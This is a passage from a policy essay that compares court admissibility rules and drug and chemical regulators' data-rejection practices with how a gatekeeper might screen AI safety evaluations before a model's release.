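- evidence that the parties could not reproduce in court
- evidence that might be lost before the trial
- records about the physical evidence of the crime
- the accused's earlier convictions.

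Lawyers could still read out a witness's earlier statement to challenge the witness's credibility, but the judge could not treat the statement as proof of what had happened. Police officers could not testify about what witnesses had told them during the investigation.

The Constitutional Court struck down both protections in 1992. In January it allowed the police testimony, reasoning that banning one group of witnesses violated equality. Five months later, it held that a statement used to challenge a witness could go into the trial file and support the verdict. A lawyer could now put a document from the investigation file before the judge as evidence by using it in cross-examination.

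Illuminati blames the failure partly on poor preparation. Italian judges were used to reading everything and saw searching for the truth as their job. They tended to widen the exceptions, and in the first years after the reform they sent the Constitutional Court far more challenges than the old code had produced in four decades. Parliament responded in 1999 by writing into the constitution that the parties must be able to contest evidence as the court hears it.

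Executives used to seeing every result might resist a file of only the admitted ones for the same reason. The exception for credibility also points to a risk in presentations. If a developer's staff are allowed to mention an excluded score "for context" when they explain an admitted one, the executives will know the score, and excluding it will have achieved little.

### Admitting first and weighing later

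Professional judges at the International Criminal Court decide both the facts and the law. Article 69 of the court's founding treaty lets them exclude evidence based on its relevance, value as proof and any unfairness it might cause. They must exclude evidence obtained by violating human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. Otherwise they have wide freedom to assess whatever the parties submit.

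Trial panels at the court have disagreed about when to make that assessment. Some ruled on each document as it came in. Others accepted documents as "submitted" and put off most questions about them until the judgment. In 2018 the Appeals Chamber accepted the second approach in a case against Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates for interfering with witnesses.

Late assessment avoids discarding a weak item that turns out to fit with others, such as the pair of 70% tests in the worked example. Its main disadvantage is that the parties learn which documents matter too late to answer them. A developer might learn on the day of the decision that its biology test counts for almost nothing, when an early ruling would have left time to run a better one.

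### How US agencies handle evidence

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs hearings at federal agencies, where an administrative law judge usually presides. Section 556(d), as printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, allows the agency to receive any oral or documentary evidence. The agency must have a policy of excluding irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious evidence, but unreliable evidence is not on that list. Reliability matters when the agency reaches its decision, which must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". The side proposing an order has the burden of proof.

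The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) holds hearings on disputes over explosives licences. Its *§ 771.82 Evidence* exempts these hearings from the Federal Rules of Evidence. The hearing judge must admit relevant evidence that a court would admit in a civil trial without a jury, and may relax the rules further if this doesn't harm either side's rights.

Section 554(d) separates the people who investigate or prosecute a case from those who decide it, without restricting the evidence. The hearing judge may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. Staff who investigated or prosecuted a case may not advise on its outcome, except openly as witnesses or lawyers. The person deciding can read a weak report but can't hear its author argue for it in private.

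An AI licensing agency could fall outside much of this protection:

- Section 554 applies only when another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. Even then, it exempts decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections", according to the text on govinfo, the government's publications site. If Congress made a licence depend only on a model's test scores, the agency might owe the developer no formal hearing.
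- The separation of staff doesn't apply to applications for initial licences. The agency's engineers could test a new model, recommend a licence and then privately advise the person deciding. Separation would apply if the agency later held a formal hearing to revoke the licence.
- It doesn't bind the agency's own head or members either, so the same people can approve an investigation and later decide the case.

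First applications are treated differently because they accuse nobody of wrongdoing and because the agency's head may need help from the engineers who understand the application best. But deciding whether to release a new model would mean ruling on a first application, so Congress would have to write any separation it wanted into the licensing law.

The agency's head can also redo the hearing judge's work. Under section 557(b) in the govinfo text, an agency reviewing an initial decision has all the powers it would have had in making that decision itself. It can limit the issues it reviews, and it doesn't have to defer to the hearing judge on the facts. For initial licences, it may replace the hearing judge's recommendation with its own tentative decision or a recommendation from a responsible employee. It can also skip the recommendation or tentative decision if it finds that urgent business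 makes doing so unavoidable.

The hearing judge's decision stays in the record, however. In *Universal Camera v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a court reviewing an agency's decision must consider the hearing judge's contrary findings. An agency head can overrule a finding that a witness lied, for example, but the disagreement makes the final decision harder to defend in court.

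An Interior Department hearing rule, *Evidence 43 C.F.R. § 4.435*, lets a party submit a written summary of evidence that the judge excluded. The reviewing board considers the judge's rulings when it decides the case, and the summary tells it roughly what was excluded without showing it the evidence itself.

### How well judges have done as gatekeepers

Research suggests that American judges became stricter after *Daubert*, but it is much less clear that they became better at telling sound science from unsound.

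In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) had judges read about an expert's research. Some versions described a sound study, while others described one that lacked a control group, had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or left room for the experimenter's bias. Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither the quality of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal made a difference.

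In the worked example, a gatekeeper like this, who can't tell sound tests from worthless ones, would help only if worthless tests were common.

Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did. Training made no difference to how they rated studies with the other two flaws.

Leaving jurors to catch these flaws would not solve the problem. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave 248 people eligible for jury service a similar task. The participants marked down the study without a control group but not the ones with a confound or experimenter bias.

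In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* (Jurs, 2015) reports that more than 90% found two of the *Daubert* criteria, general acceptance and peer review, useful. But the law professor Margaret Berger, interviewed by the science journalist Raloff, said the same survey showed that judges had little understanding of hypothesis testing or of what error rates mean.

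Jurs's own survey of 158 judges in six states found a similar preference for criteria that don't require much knowledge of science. Of these judges, 96% found general acceptance helpful, and 70% found error rates helpful. Only about one in six of the judges Jurs invited gave complete answers, so the respondents may not be typical. A gatekeeper for AI evaluations who relied on general acceptance would have admitted SWE-bench Verified for as long as the field used it, despite its broken tasks.

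Judges can get expert help, but few do. Of the 118 judges in Jurs's survey who had ruled on a challenge to an expert's reliability, 9 had used an independent expert and 4 had used a special master, an outsider appointed to assist the court. *Judicial Gatekeeping* (Eckerd, 2026) surveyed 35 criminal judges in Oklahoma about forensic science. Most thought it important to consider scientific standards when ruling on an expert, but did not believe they had enough access to information about those standards. The sample is small and comes from one state, but its results fit the older findings.

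These are mainly reasons to choose gatekeepers for their technical skill. Federal judges hear every kind of case, while a gatekeeper for AI releases could employ people whose job is to build evaluations and find their flaws. Nobody has shown how much better these specialists would do than judges, and the experiment with trained judges suggests that general scientific training isn't enough.

### What happened to the evidence

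Dixon and Gill (2002), in *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, examined federal court opinions from 1980 to 1999 and found that judges tightened their standards after *Daubert*. According to Jurs, the reliability of expert evidence had a 68% to 71% chance of coming up in the four years before the decision and a 76% to 89% chance in the four years after.

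Surveys of federal judges suggest the same. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Miletich and colleagues, 2002) describes the surveys, which the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, ran in 1991 and 1998. According to Raloff, the share of judges who had admitted all the expert evidence in their latest trial fell from 75% to 59%.

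The share of evidence that judges excluded rose and then fell. *Judges exclude expert testimony* (Badertscher, 2002) reports Dixon and Gill's conclusion that the parties had responded by offering better evidence. If so, a gatekeeper can improve even the tests it doesn't exclude, as when the developer in the worked example switches from a light test to a thorough one.

However, the fall has other possible explanations. Lawyers with weak experts may have settled, dropped their cases or gone elsewhere. Victor Schwartz, a lawyer for a group that supported stricter standards, told Badertscher that plaintiffs were moving to state courts with looser rules. Dixon and Gill did not show that trial outcomes improved, and Dixon cautioned that *Daubert* might not have caused the change in standards.

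Chile's experience suggests that people improve their evidence only if its exclusion affects them. Aristegui Spikin reports that when the Carabineros, one of Chile's two national police forces, was asked how many of its 2017 arrests judges had later declared illegal, it kept no such records. Rodríguez Vega adds that officers often never hear that a court excluded their evidence. An American plaintiff, by contrast, may lose the case if the court excludes their expert. For exclusion to improve tests at an AI company, the gatekeeper would have to tell the team why it rejected their test, and the company would have to delay the launch until someone repeated it.

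Strict screening also takes time. *Timing of Disposition of Daubert Motions in Federal District Courts* finds that, in rulings from 2003 to 2014, judges took an average of 84 days to decide a challenge to an expert after the lawyers had filed all their arguments. SecureBio had four days to test Astra. A gatekeeper working to a launch schedule would need to set its criteria, and preferably review the test plans, before any results arrived.

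### What a release decision could borrow

The record-keeping rules don't depend on a jury or opposing parties. A gatekeeper could give reasons for each exclusion and file a short summary of the excluded result with a reviewing body, such as a committee of the board, without sending it to the executives. If the executives or an agency's head overruled the gatekeeper, both decisions could stay in the file, as they do after a US agency hearing. The equivalent of the ban on working under the investigators is that the gatekeeper should not report to the manager responsible for the launch.

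The case for hiding evidence applies less well to AI evaluations, because much of it depends on what jurors can't do. Executives can question the testers, ask for another week and explain their decision in writing. It is therefore safer to show them a weak result with a warning attached, provided they have the time and inclination to do those things.

The opposing party is the hardest part of the court system to replace in AI release decisions. An American judge can wait for the other side's lawyers to find flaws in a study. In Jurs's survey, two-thirds of judges saw a challenge in no more than 5% of cases with experts. In a release decision, the developer supplies most of the evidence and has little reason to attack a reassuring result. The gatekeeper would have to examine every important result without waiting for a challenge, or pay someone to argue against it.

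Appeals have the same gap, because a developer will contest the exclusion of a reassuring result but has every reason to accept the exclusion of a warning. Chile lets only one side appeal against exclusions of evidence before trial. A release process would be equally one-sided unless the evaluators who produced a warning, including those outside the company, could appeal against its exclusion.

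## Regulators that exclude data before review

Drug and chemical regulators get most of their evidence from the company that wants approval, as a gatekeeper for AI releases would. Since the 1970s, regulators have set rules for how laboratories must work, and they can reject a study if the laboratory broke those rules.

### Good Laboratory Practice

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested chemicals on animals for manufacturers and government agencies. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, according to *Ashamed to Put My Name to It* (2023). In the 1970s, investigators discovered that it had falsified data. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already registered some pesticides based on IBT's work, and many of them needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983, shortly before the EPA announced its own laboratory standards, a federal court in Chicago convicted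 three former IBT officials of mail fraud and of lying to the government.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, food additives and medical devices, had acted earlier. Its inspectors found in the 1970s that some safety studies did not follow acceptable practice, as the FDA recalls in its history of the rules. On 22 December 1978 it issued regulations on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). These cover safety tests on animals and other laboratory systems, but not trials on people. Among other things, a laboratory needs:

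- an approved protocol that describes the methods and how the laboratory will control bias
- a quality assurance unit that does not include the study's director
- raw data complete enough for an inspector to reconstruct the study
- a final report that includes the findings of each scientist involved.

The FDA (1978) planned to inspect every laboratory every two years and to presume that studies from compliant laboratories were valid. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the FDA can accept a study that the breach did not affect, ask the company to prove that the study is valid, or reject the study.

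The FDA can disqualify a whole laboratory under a procedure reproduced in its *Disqualification*. The FDA Commissioner must find that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged its studies, and that a lesser penalty would not make it comply. The laboratory can ask for a hearing, and the Commissioner must state the basis for the final order.

Once the FDA disqualifies a laboratory, no study it begins afterward can support an application unless the FDA reinstates the laboratory. The FDA may also presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable and require the company relying on them to show otherwise. If the company can't, the agency excludes the data, which can be a reason to withdraw approval from a product already on sale.

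### Mutual acceptance of data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, made GLP an international rule for admitting data. In 1981 its council decided that member countries must accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's GLP principles and its Test Guidelines, which describe how to run standard tests. In 1989 the council added that each country must have procedures to inspect laboratories and audit studies. According to the Government of Canada, it also limited the duty to accept data to countries with an authority that does this.

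The OECD describes the system as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere", but the receiving country can interpret the results for itself. This separates admissibility from weight unusually cleanly. If a Japanese laboratory tests a pesticide under the rules, German regulators have to consider the study, but they can still conclude that it shows the pesticide is dangerous, and the Japanese inspectors have no say in how they interpret it.

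A similar agreement could spare AI developers from repeating an evaluation for several governments. But it would depend on stable, agreed tests, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified less than two years after curating it. Governments might find it easier to agree on the records an evaluator must keep than on the test.

### Studies that count only as warnings

A study that the FDA rejects under its good laboratory practice (GLP) rules cannot count "in support of" an application, but the company must still submit the study's results if another rule requires them. In 1978 the FDA wrote that it would apply the same standard of review to unfavourable data as to favourable data, but that a study that broke the GLP rules might still contain valid evidence of a hazard.

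These two positions are compatible because, as with the light biology test, the same defect can invalidate a reassuring result without invalidating a warning. If technicians examined only half the animals and found tumours in most of those, the result would still be alarming.

The EPA's rule for industrial chemicals makes the difference more explicit. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the EPA will not treat its data as reliable for showing that a chemical does not present a risk, but the rule does not stop the agency from using the same data to show that the chemical does present one (FDA, 2004).

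The FDA also anticipated that companies might abandon a study that was going badly. Twenty-three comments on its proposal objected to keeping records of discontinued studies. The agency kept the requirement, arguing that it should have access to data from any study a company had meant to submit, particularly if the company stopped because the substance did harm at very low doses. Similarly, an AI developer that halts an evaluation after worrying results on the first day should have to keep and disclose the logs.

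So regulators adopted decades ago much of the approach that the worked example favoured, excluding defective reassuring results but passing on flawed warnings.

### Inspectors and reviewers at the FDA

For clinical trials, which test drugs on people, the FDA separates inspection from review. The steps appear in FDA's *Office of Scientific Investigations Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* (2024):

1. The Office of Scientific Investigations and the drug's reviewers choose which trial sites to check.
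2. Field investigators from another office inspect the sites.
3. The Office of Scientific Investigations evaluates their findings and writes a summary.
4. The reviewers in the Office of New Drugs use the summary when they decide on the application.

In the 2023 fiscal year the investigations office completed 128 of these summaries, which involved 418 inspections and remote assessments.

A bad inspection does not automatically exclude the data, according to *Notification of Interested Parties* (2025) from the FDA's veterinary centre. Its inspection office places each inspection in one of three classes, the worst being "Official Action Indicated". The offices that review applications decide separately whether to reject the data.

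The two decisions can differ because inspectors judge the laboratory, while reviewers judge whether a particular study can support an approval. Suppose some animals caught an illness during a drug trial. If the staff recorded it and followed the protocol, the laboratory may pass its inspection, but the illness could still make the results useless. The burden of proof also differs, because inspectors need evidence that a laboratory did something wrong, whereas reviewers can reject data because the company has not shown that its drug works.

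The veterinary centre defines "data rejection" as "discounting or otherwise declining to consider data", so the term covers both whether data are admitted and how much weight they get. Its inspectors are therefore more like assessors than gatekeepers, and its reviewers see the data they reject. Separating inspectors from reviewers gives the reviewers expert advice about the laboratory but does not stop a bad study from influencing them.

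The FDA divides the work on generic drugs similarly. A generic's maker usually has to show bioequivalence, meaning the drug reaches the body at about the same rate and in the same amount as the brand-name version. Ren (2026), in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, explains that one FDA office classifies laboratory inspections. A review division evaluates whether the data are reliable and can ask for an inspection if something looks wrong.

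In one of Ren's cases, a laboratory gave a generic and its brand-name equivalent to two groups of volunteers a week apart. The drug's peak level in the blood was 2.86 times as high with the generic as with the brand in one group, but 0.32 times as high in the other. Reviewers suspected that somebody had swapped samples. Inspectors then found a notebook listing pairs of volunteers with nearly identical results. Reviewers also noticed that some drugs had failed in larger studies elsewhere and passed in smaller ones at this laboratory.

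The protocol alone would not have revealed any of this. That is a strong argument for letting a gatekeeper see the results, even though knowing them might sway the ruling. It is also a reason to have a gatekeeper who works with many companies, because some faults appear only when someone compares different companies' files.

### The rejection of Raptim's data

Raptim Research, a contract laboratory in Navi Mumbai, India, ran tests for generic drug makers. Some of the tests measured how much of a drug passed through pieces of donated human skin. FDA staff inspected the laboratory in April 2023 and later analysed its data across several applications.

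Eight skin donors in one study had results that closely matched those of eight different donors in another. Almost all the matching measurements differed by less than 20%, a difference Raptim's own procedures allowed when it measured one sample twice. The data therefore suggested that Raptim had reused skin samples under new names.

According to the FDA's (2025) letter to Raptim, the company argued in its defence that well-controlled tests can produce similar results and that outside auditors had found no evidence of reused samples. It also removed 14 similar profiles from one study and reported that the drug still passed. The FDA replied that it would not expect a laboratory's records to document falsification, and that removing suspicious data does not explain where they came from.

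On 28 March 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it would not accept any of Raptim's in vitro studies (those done outside a living body). If such a study was essential, the drug's maker had to repeat it at another laboratory. Makers of drugs already approved had 30 days to decide whether to repeat the essential studies or ask the FDA to withdraw approval.

The drugs could stay on the market in the meantime. The FDA gave certain products a "BX" rating, meaning it does not recommend automatically substituting them for the brand-name drug. It had found no indication that the affected drugs were unsafe or ineffective.

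The FDA treated Raptim's studies on living people differently. It was concerned that Raptim had rejected valid measurements and repeated them, which could let the company keep testing until it got the result it wanted. Reviewers would consider these studies case by case, and a company could justify the data, reanalyse the samples or run a new study. This seems right, because the effect of repeated measurements might differ from study to study, whereas falsification had left no basis for trusting the skin tests.

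Excluding everything a laboratory produced can affect many products. In 2021 the FDA rejected data from two other contract laboratories, Synchron and Panexcell. More than 100 generic drug applications, and possibly 200, lost their rating as substitutes, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. Some of the studies may have been sound. But the drug makers had the burden of proof, and having to pay for a repeat study did not necessarily end a product.

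The Raptim case also took 23 months from inspection to rejection. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so a gatekeeper that discovers falsified evaluations would need to reopen old decisions as well as reject new evidence.

After three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, some members of Congress urged the FDA to adopt a stricter rule and reject clinical data from Chinese sites it had not recently audited, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. In September 2026, four senior officials wrote in FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* that the agency must be able to validate clinical data wherever a trial takes place.

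The lawmakers' rule would be easier to apply, but it would exclude sound trials that no inspector had visited. Since the FDA chooses which sites to inspect, its choices would partly determine which companies could seek approval. A rule that admitted only AI evaluations audited by a government institute would have the same weakness if the institute had few auditors.

### The EPA's Human Studies Review Board

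In the 1990s and early 2000s, some pesticide makers gave volunteers small doses of their products, partly to persuade the EPA to relax its limits. Congress responded with a provision in the EPA's 2006 funding law. The agency then wrote rules for such research and set up the Human Studies Review Board, a panel of outside experts.

The Board reviews a study at two stages. The rule, published on govinfo, requires researchers to submit their plans to the EPA before they begin, and the Board comments on those plans. After the study, EPA staff review its science and ethics and document their conclusions. The rule requires the EPA to send covered studies to the Board if it decides to rely on the data.

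The EPA makes the final decision. The Board's duties are "solely" advisory, according to EPA's *Human Studies Review Board Charter* (2026), and the Board reports to the agency's head through an EPA official. It has about 14 members, none of them EPA employees, and expects to hold up to four meetings a year, normally open to the public. Running it costs about $190,000 a year.

The Board's early review of plans is probably its most useful feature for AI evaluations. An evaluator can still fix a weak design at that stage, and nobody yet knows whose case the result will help. The later review is more limited because it happens only after EPA staff decide to use the data. The Board can warn staff against relying on a bad study, but staff need not ask the Board about a good study they have decided to ignore.

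Regulations generally bar the EPA from relying on pesticide research that intentionally exposed pregnant or nursing women or children, or on research with serious ethical failings. Like illegally seized evidence in Chile, the excluded data may be accurate.

Section 1706 of the same regulations lets the EPA use otherwise unacceptable research if it is crucial to justifying a stricter restriction that would better protect public health. Here too, the regulator may be able to use a study as evidence that a product is unsafe even though a company couldn't use it as evidence that the product is safe. The agency must first get the Board's views and invite public comment, and it must publish a full explanation.

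### The dispute over bisphenol A

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) makes fraud and careless record-keeping easier to detect, but it can't ensure that a study is designed to answer the right question. Critics argued that regulators had mistaken GLP compliance for good study design in the case of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics and food-can linings that can mimic the hormone oestrogen.

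In 2008 an FDA draft assessment found BPA safe at the levels people were consuming. It relied heavily on two large, industry-funded studies of rats and mice led by the toxicologist Rochelle Tyl, both of which followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules. Many university studies had reported effects in animals at much lower doses, but most did not follow GLP and the FDA gave them little weight.

Myers and colleagues (2009) criticised this in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data*. They argued that the FDA and its European counterpart had treated two studies as superior to hundreds of publicly funded ones. In their view, reliable science depends on independent replication and sensitive methods, and GLP requires neither. They also argued that Tyl's rats came from a strain that responds weakly to oestrogen. ENSSER, a network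 of scientists critical of industry testing, also argues that GLP does not guarantee scientific quality.

Tyl replied the same year that exploratory research and safety testing have different purposes. Many of the university studies used few animals or only one or two doses, and some injected BPA, although people mostly swallow it. Her studies used large groups, a wide range of doses and methods that regulators had already validated. Regulators could also inspect the raw data, which they usually can't do with a journal article. These are good reasons to give a study more weight, and some concern its design rather than its paperwork.

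They are weaker reasons to ignore the other studies. GLP was never meant to determine which university studies regulators could consider. The FDA told companies in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) that the rules did not apply to independent scientists' published safety studies. In October 2008, a panel of the FDA's Science Board disagreed with leaving so many non-GLP studies out of the BPA assessment.

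The US government then tried to reconcile the two sides with a joint project called CLARITY-BPA. FDA scientists ran a large GLP study and shared animals and tissue with university researchers. In 2018 the FDA scientists reported minimal effects, while several university teams reported changes even at the lowest dose. Using animals from the same experiment did not settle the argument, because the two sides measured different things and disagreed about which changes counted as harm.

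The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), meanwhile, reduced its estimate of how much BPA a person can safely consume every day.

| Year | Tolerable daily intake per kilogram of body weight | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 50 micrograms | Tyl's rat and mouse studies |
| 2015 | 4 micrograms (temporary) | Kidney changes in Tyl's mice |
| 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | Immune changes in mice in a university study |

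The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) 2023 limit on daily intake of BPA was 20,000 times lower than its 2015 limit. EFSA had reviewed hundreds of newer studies, assessing each for bias without requiring that it follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). It chose an increase in a type of immune cell linked to inflammation as the most sensitive effect. By EFSA's earlier estimates, average dietary exposure was far above the new limit. In December 2024, the European Union adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food.

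Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed with EFSA, partly because it doubted that the change in immune cells would lead to disease. It proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's but 20 times lower than the 2015 limit. The European Medicines Agency also objected to EFSA's approach.

EFSA's new limit strengthens Myers and colleagues' case against using GLP as a filter, though it doesn't prove that they were right about how harmful BPA is. The German institute and EFSA could argue about what the immune study meant because EFSA had admitted it. A regulator that looked only at GLP studies would not have had that argument.

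An AI gatekeeper could make the same mistake by admitting only tests from accredited evaluators with perfect logs. That would favour organisations with money and access, and could exclude an independent researcher who found a serious jailbreak with an ordinary customer account. Anyone can try to reproduce a jailbreak, so the gatekeeper could check whether it works and give less weight to who reported it.

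### The EPA's rule on unpublished data

In January 2021, two weeks before President Trump's first term ended, the EPA issued a rule on the studies behind its most important regulations. Under the rule, the agency would usually give greater consideration to studies whose dose-response data, which relate the amount of exposure to the amount of harm, were available for independent validation. A 2018 draft would have gone further by barring the EPA from relying on studies whose data were not public, unless the agency's head granted an exemption.

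Critics objected that everyone knew which studies the rule would hurt. One was the Six Cities study, published in 1993, in which Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults and found higher death rates in cities with more fine-particle pollution. The researchers had promised to keep participants' health records confidential. Their findings helped to justify costly limits on air pollution, and industry groups and some Republicans in Congress had spent years demanding the data. Manufacturers' animal studies could satisfy the rule more easily because they involve no medical privacy.

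The rule's defenders argued that the public should not have to obey expensive regulations based on data that outsiders can't check. Scientists in several fields had failed to reproduce well-known results, and peer reviewers rarely reanalyse the raw data. The EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, pointed out that the final rule did not ban any study. It allowed for restricted access to confidential data and let him exempt a study.

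The principle is sound, but public release is only one way to apply it. In 2000 the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund, published an independent reanalysis of the Six Cities data. Its team worked with the original records under confidentiality and largely confirmed the findings. A rule requiring that kind of check would have tested the study's reliability without penalising it for keeping patient records confidential. The accusation of deciding outcomes in advance is therefore strong against the 2018 draft and weaker against the final rule, although the final rule still let the agency's head choose which studies to exempt.

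The courts never ruled on whether the criterion was good. The EPA had issued the rule under a law that lets agencies manage their internal affairs. On 27 January 2021 a federal judge in Montana, Brian Morris, found that the rule was substantive, not procedural, and so could not take effect immediately. The Biden administration then asked him to vacate it, and he did on 1 February.

AI evaluators have their own reasons for secrecy. SecureBio keeps some biology tasks private so that models can't train on them, and publishing the details of a successful test could help somebody build a weapon. If a gatekeeper admitted only evaluations with public questions and transcripts, it would exclude some of the best evidence of danger and keep benchmarks that models may have memorised. It is better to let a qualified outsider inspect the material confidentially, as STREAM allows.

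### What the 2025 order changed

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that applies to agencies across the federal government. It lists nine qualities their science should have, including reproducibility, transparency, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. The order did not bring back the EPA's rule.

The order requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, but only those they hold and can release under privacy and confidentiality law. An agency that has never held a study's patient records therefore has none to release, and the order does not forbid it to use the study. Employees may not knowingly rely on information that resulted from scientific misconduct. For other evidence, the order calls for a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, in which agencies weigh each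 piece by its quality and relevance.

As written, this is closer to grading evidence than to excluding it. The larger change is in who enforces the standards. Each agency head must assign a senior appointee to handle alleged violations, and that person can correct scientific information and refer employees for discipline. Supporters see this as a way to make agencies follow standards that scientists already endorse. Many scientists objected that an appointee could use words such as "reproducible" to dismiss inconvenient research, since almost any study is imperfect on at least one of the nine qualities. The appointee answers to the same agency head who decides on the regulation, and the order creates no independent body to hear appeals.

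## Assessors who grade evidence but cannot exclude it

The FDA's laboratory inspectors are assessors, who grade evidence but can't keep it from decision-makers. Governments have used assessors for chemicals, food, medicines and weapons, and have disagreed for more than 40 years about how separate assessors should be from decision-makers.

### The 1983 report on risk assessment

In the 1970s, US agencies repeatedly faced disputes over whether substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde were dangerous at the levels people encountered. Critics doubted that an agency's own scientists could judge this objectively. A bill, H.R. 638, would have sent disputed science to a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists, whose findings would bind the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a panel whose findings would be advisory but presumed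 valid until someone rebutted them.

Congress ordered a study of these ideas, which became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Its committee wanted agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment uses the evidence to describe what harm a substance could do, how many people it could affect and how uncertain those estimates are. Risk management weighs that harm against costs, feasibility and politics to decide what to do. The committee warned that if people believe the cost of a ban influenced the science, the science loses credibility and the ban may lose legitimacy.

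But it advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation, partly because assessment is never purely scientific. Researchers give rats large doses of a chemical, while people usually get tiny ones, so an assessor has to choose a curve to estimate the risk of small doses from the results of large ones. The data often fit several curves, and choosing the most cautious is partly a policy decision. A new organisation would have to make the same choices and answer for them politically.

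Assessors and decision-makers also need to talk to each other. Assessors must know which restrictions are under consideration before they can estimate exposure under each, and new options emerge as the work proceeds. Decision-makers need to ask how much an estimate depends on one assumption. The committee had seen communication suffer and work slow down when the assessors belonged to another organisation, such as the institute that did research for the workplace safety regulator. An agency that relied on outside assessors might also lose the scientists it needed to understand their reports.

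Finally, the committee thought that reorganisation would not solve the main problem, which was a shortage of data.

The committee compared agencies with different degrees of separation and found no clear link between an agency's structure and the quality of its assessments. This is weak evidence because the agencies also differed in their laws, staff and history, and the committee acknowledged relying heavily on its members' own experience. It could have missed a real benefit of separation.

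The FDA's experiment with boards of inquiry went badly. Each board was made up of three independent scientists, who heard scientific disputes. According to *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1983 report, the only board to have finished its work by then took over a year to consider the sweetener aspartame. It concluded that the FDA should not approve the product, but the FDA Commissioner overruled the board.

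The committee recommended keeping assessors inside the agencies and making their work easier to check:

- The agency should publish a written assessment before it decides, separating scientific findings from policy choices.
- An independent panel should review the assessment before the agency announces its plans. The agency could reject the panel's advice but would have to show that it had considered it.
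- Uniform guidelines should settle in advance how assessors bridge gaps in the data.

The committee also wanted panels to be able to review decisions not to regulate. The EPA's Human Studies Review Board lacks an equivalent power.

Assessors of AI safety evaluations would need such guidelines too. When a model's hacking score is still rising at the largest budget tested, someone has to estimate what an attacker with ten times that budget could do. Evaluators could agree on a method for making that estimate before they know which model it will favor.

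### Europe's separate food authority

The European Union chose the organisational separation that the committee had advised against. Through the early 1990s, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". In March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. The same ministry was responsible for food safety and for supporting farmers. After another scandal, over dioxins in Belgian animal feed, the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002.

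The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks but can't approve or block a product. The European Commission and national governments decide what to allow. They must take EFSA's opinion into account, but EFSA's founding law also lets them consider other legitimate factors and act with caution when the science is uncertain.

This design protects the assessment from ministers but not necessarily from industry. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that EFSA and three other EU agencies were not managing conflicts of interest adequately. In 2017 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 46% of the experts on EFSA's panels had financial conflicts of interest. EFSA tightened its rules, but it has also argued that excluding everyone with any link to industry would deprive it of expertise it needs. Both the criticism and EFSA's defense have merit, and an AI assessor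 would face the same shortage of experts without industry ties.

A second complaint concerned secrecy. In 2015 EFSA concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic". The two bodies asked somewhat different questions, and EFSA also used unpublished company studies that outsiders could not check. The EU responded with a law, in force since 2021, that makes most of these studies public. Companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application. If they leave that study out without a good reason, the application is invalid.

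EFSA now has a narrow admission rule alongside its grading. The rule stops a company from removing a bad study from the file, though it doesn't exclude the study itself. A similar rule would help protect against an AI developer that runs a test five times and reports only the best result.

The criticism closest to the 1983 committee's concerns is that EFSA makes policy choices inside scientific opinions. When it cut its limit for bisphenol A, it treated a change in immune cells as a sign of harm, and Germany's risk institute disagreed. Deciding how early a warning sign should count is partly a judgment about how cautious to be, and EFSA's panel was not elected to make it. Defenders can reply that the disagreement was public. When EFSA and a national body disagree on the science, EFSA's founding law requires them to resolve the dispute or publish a joint explanation of it. EFSA and the German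 institute published one in 2023. The international food standards body, Codex Alimentarius, also advises decision-makers to make such policy choices before an assessment begins, in consultation with the assessors.

### Joint assessments of new medicines

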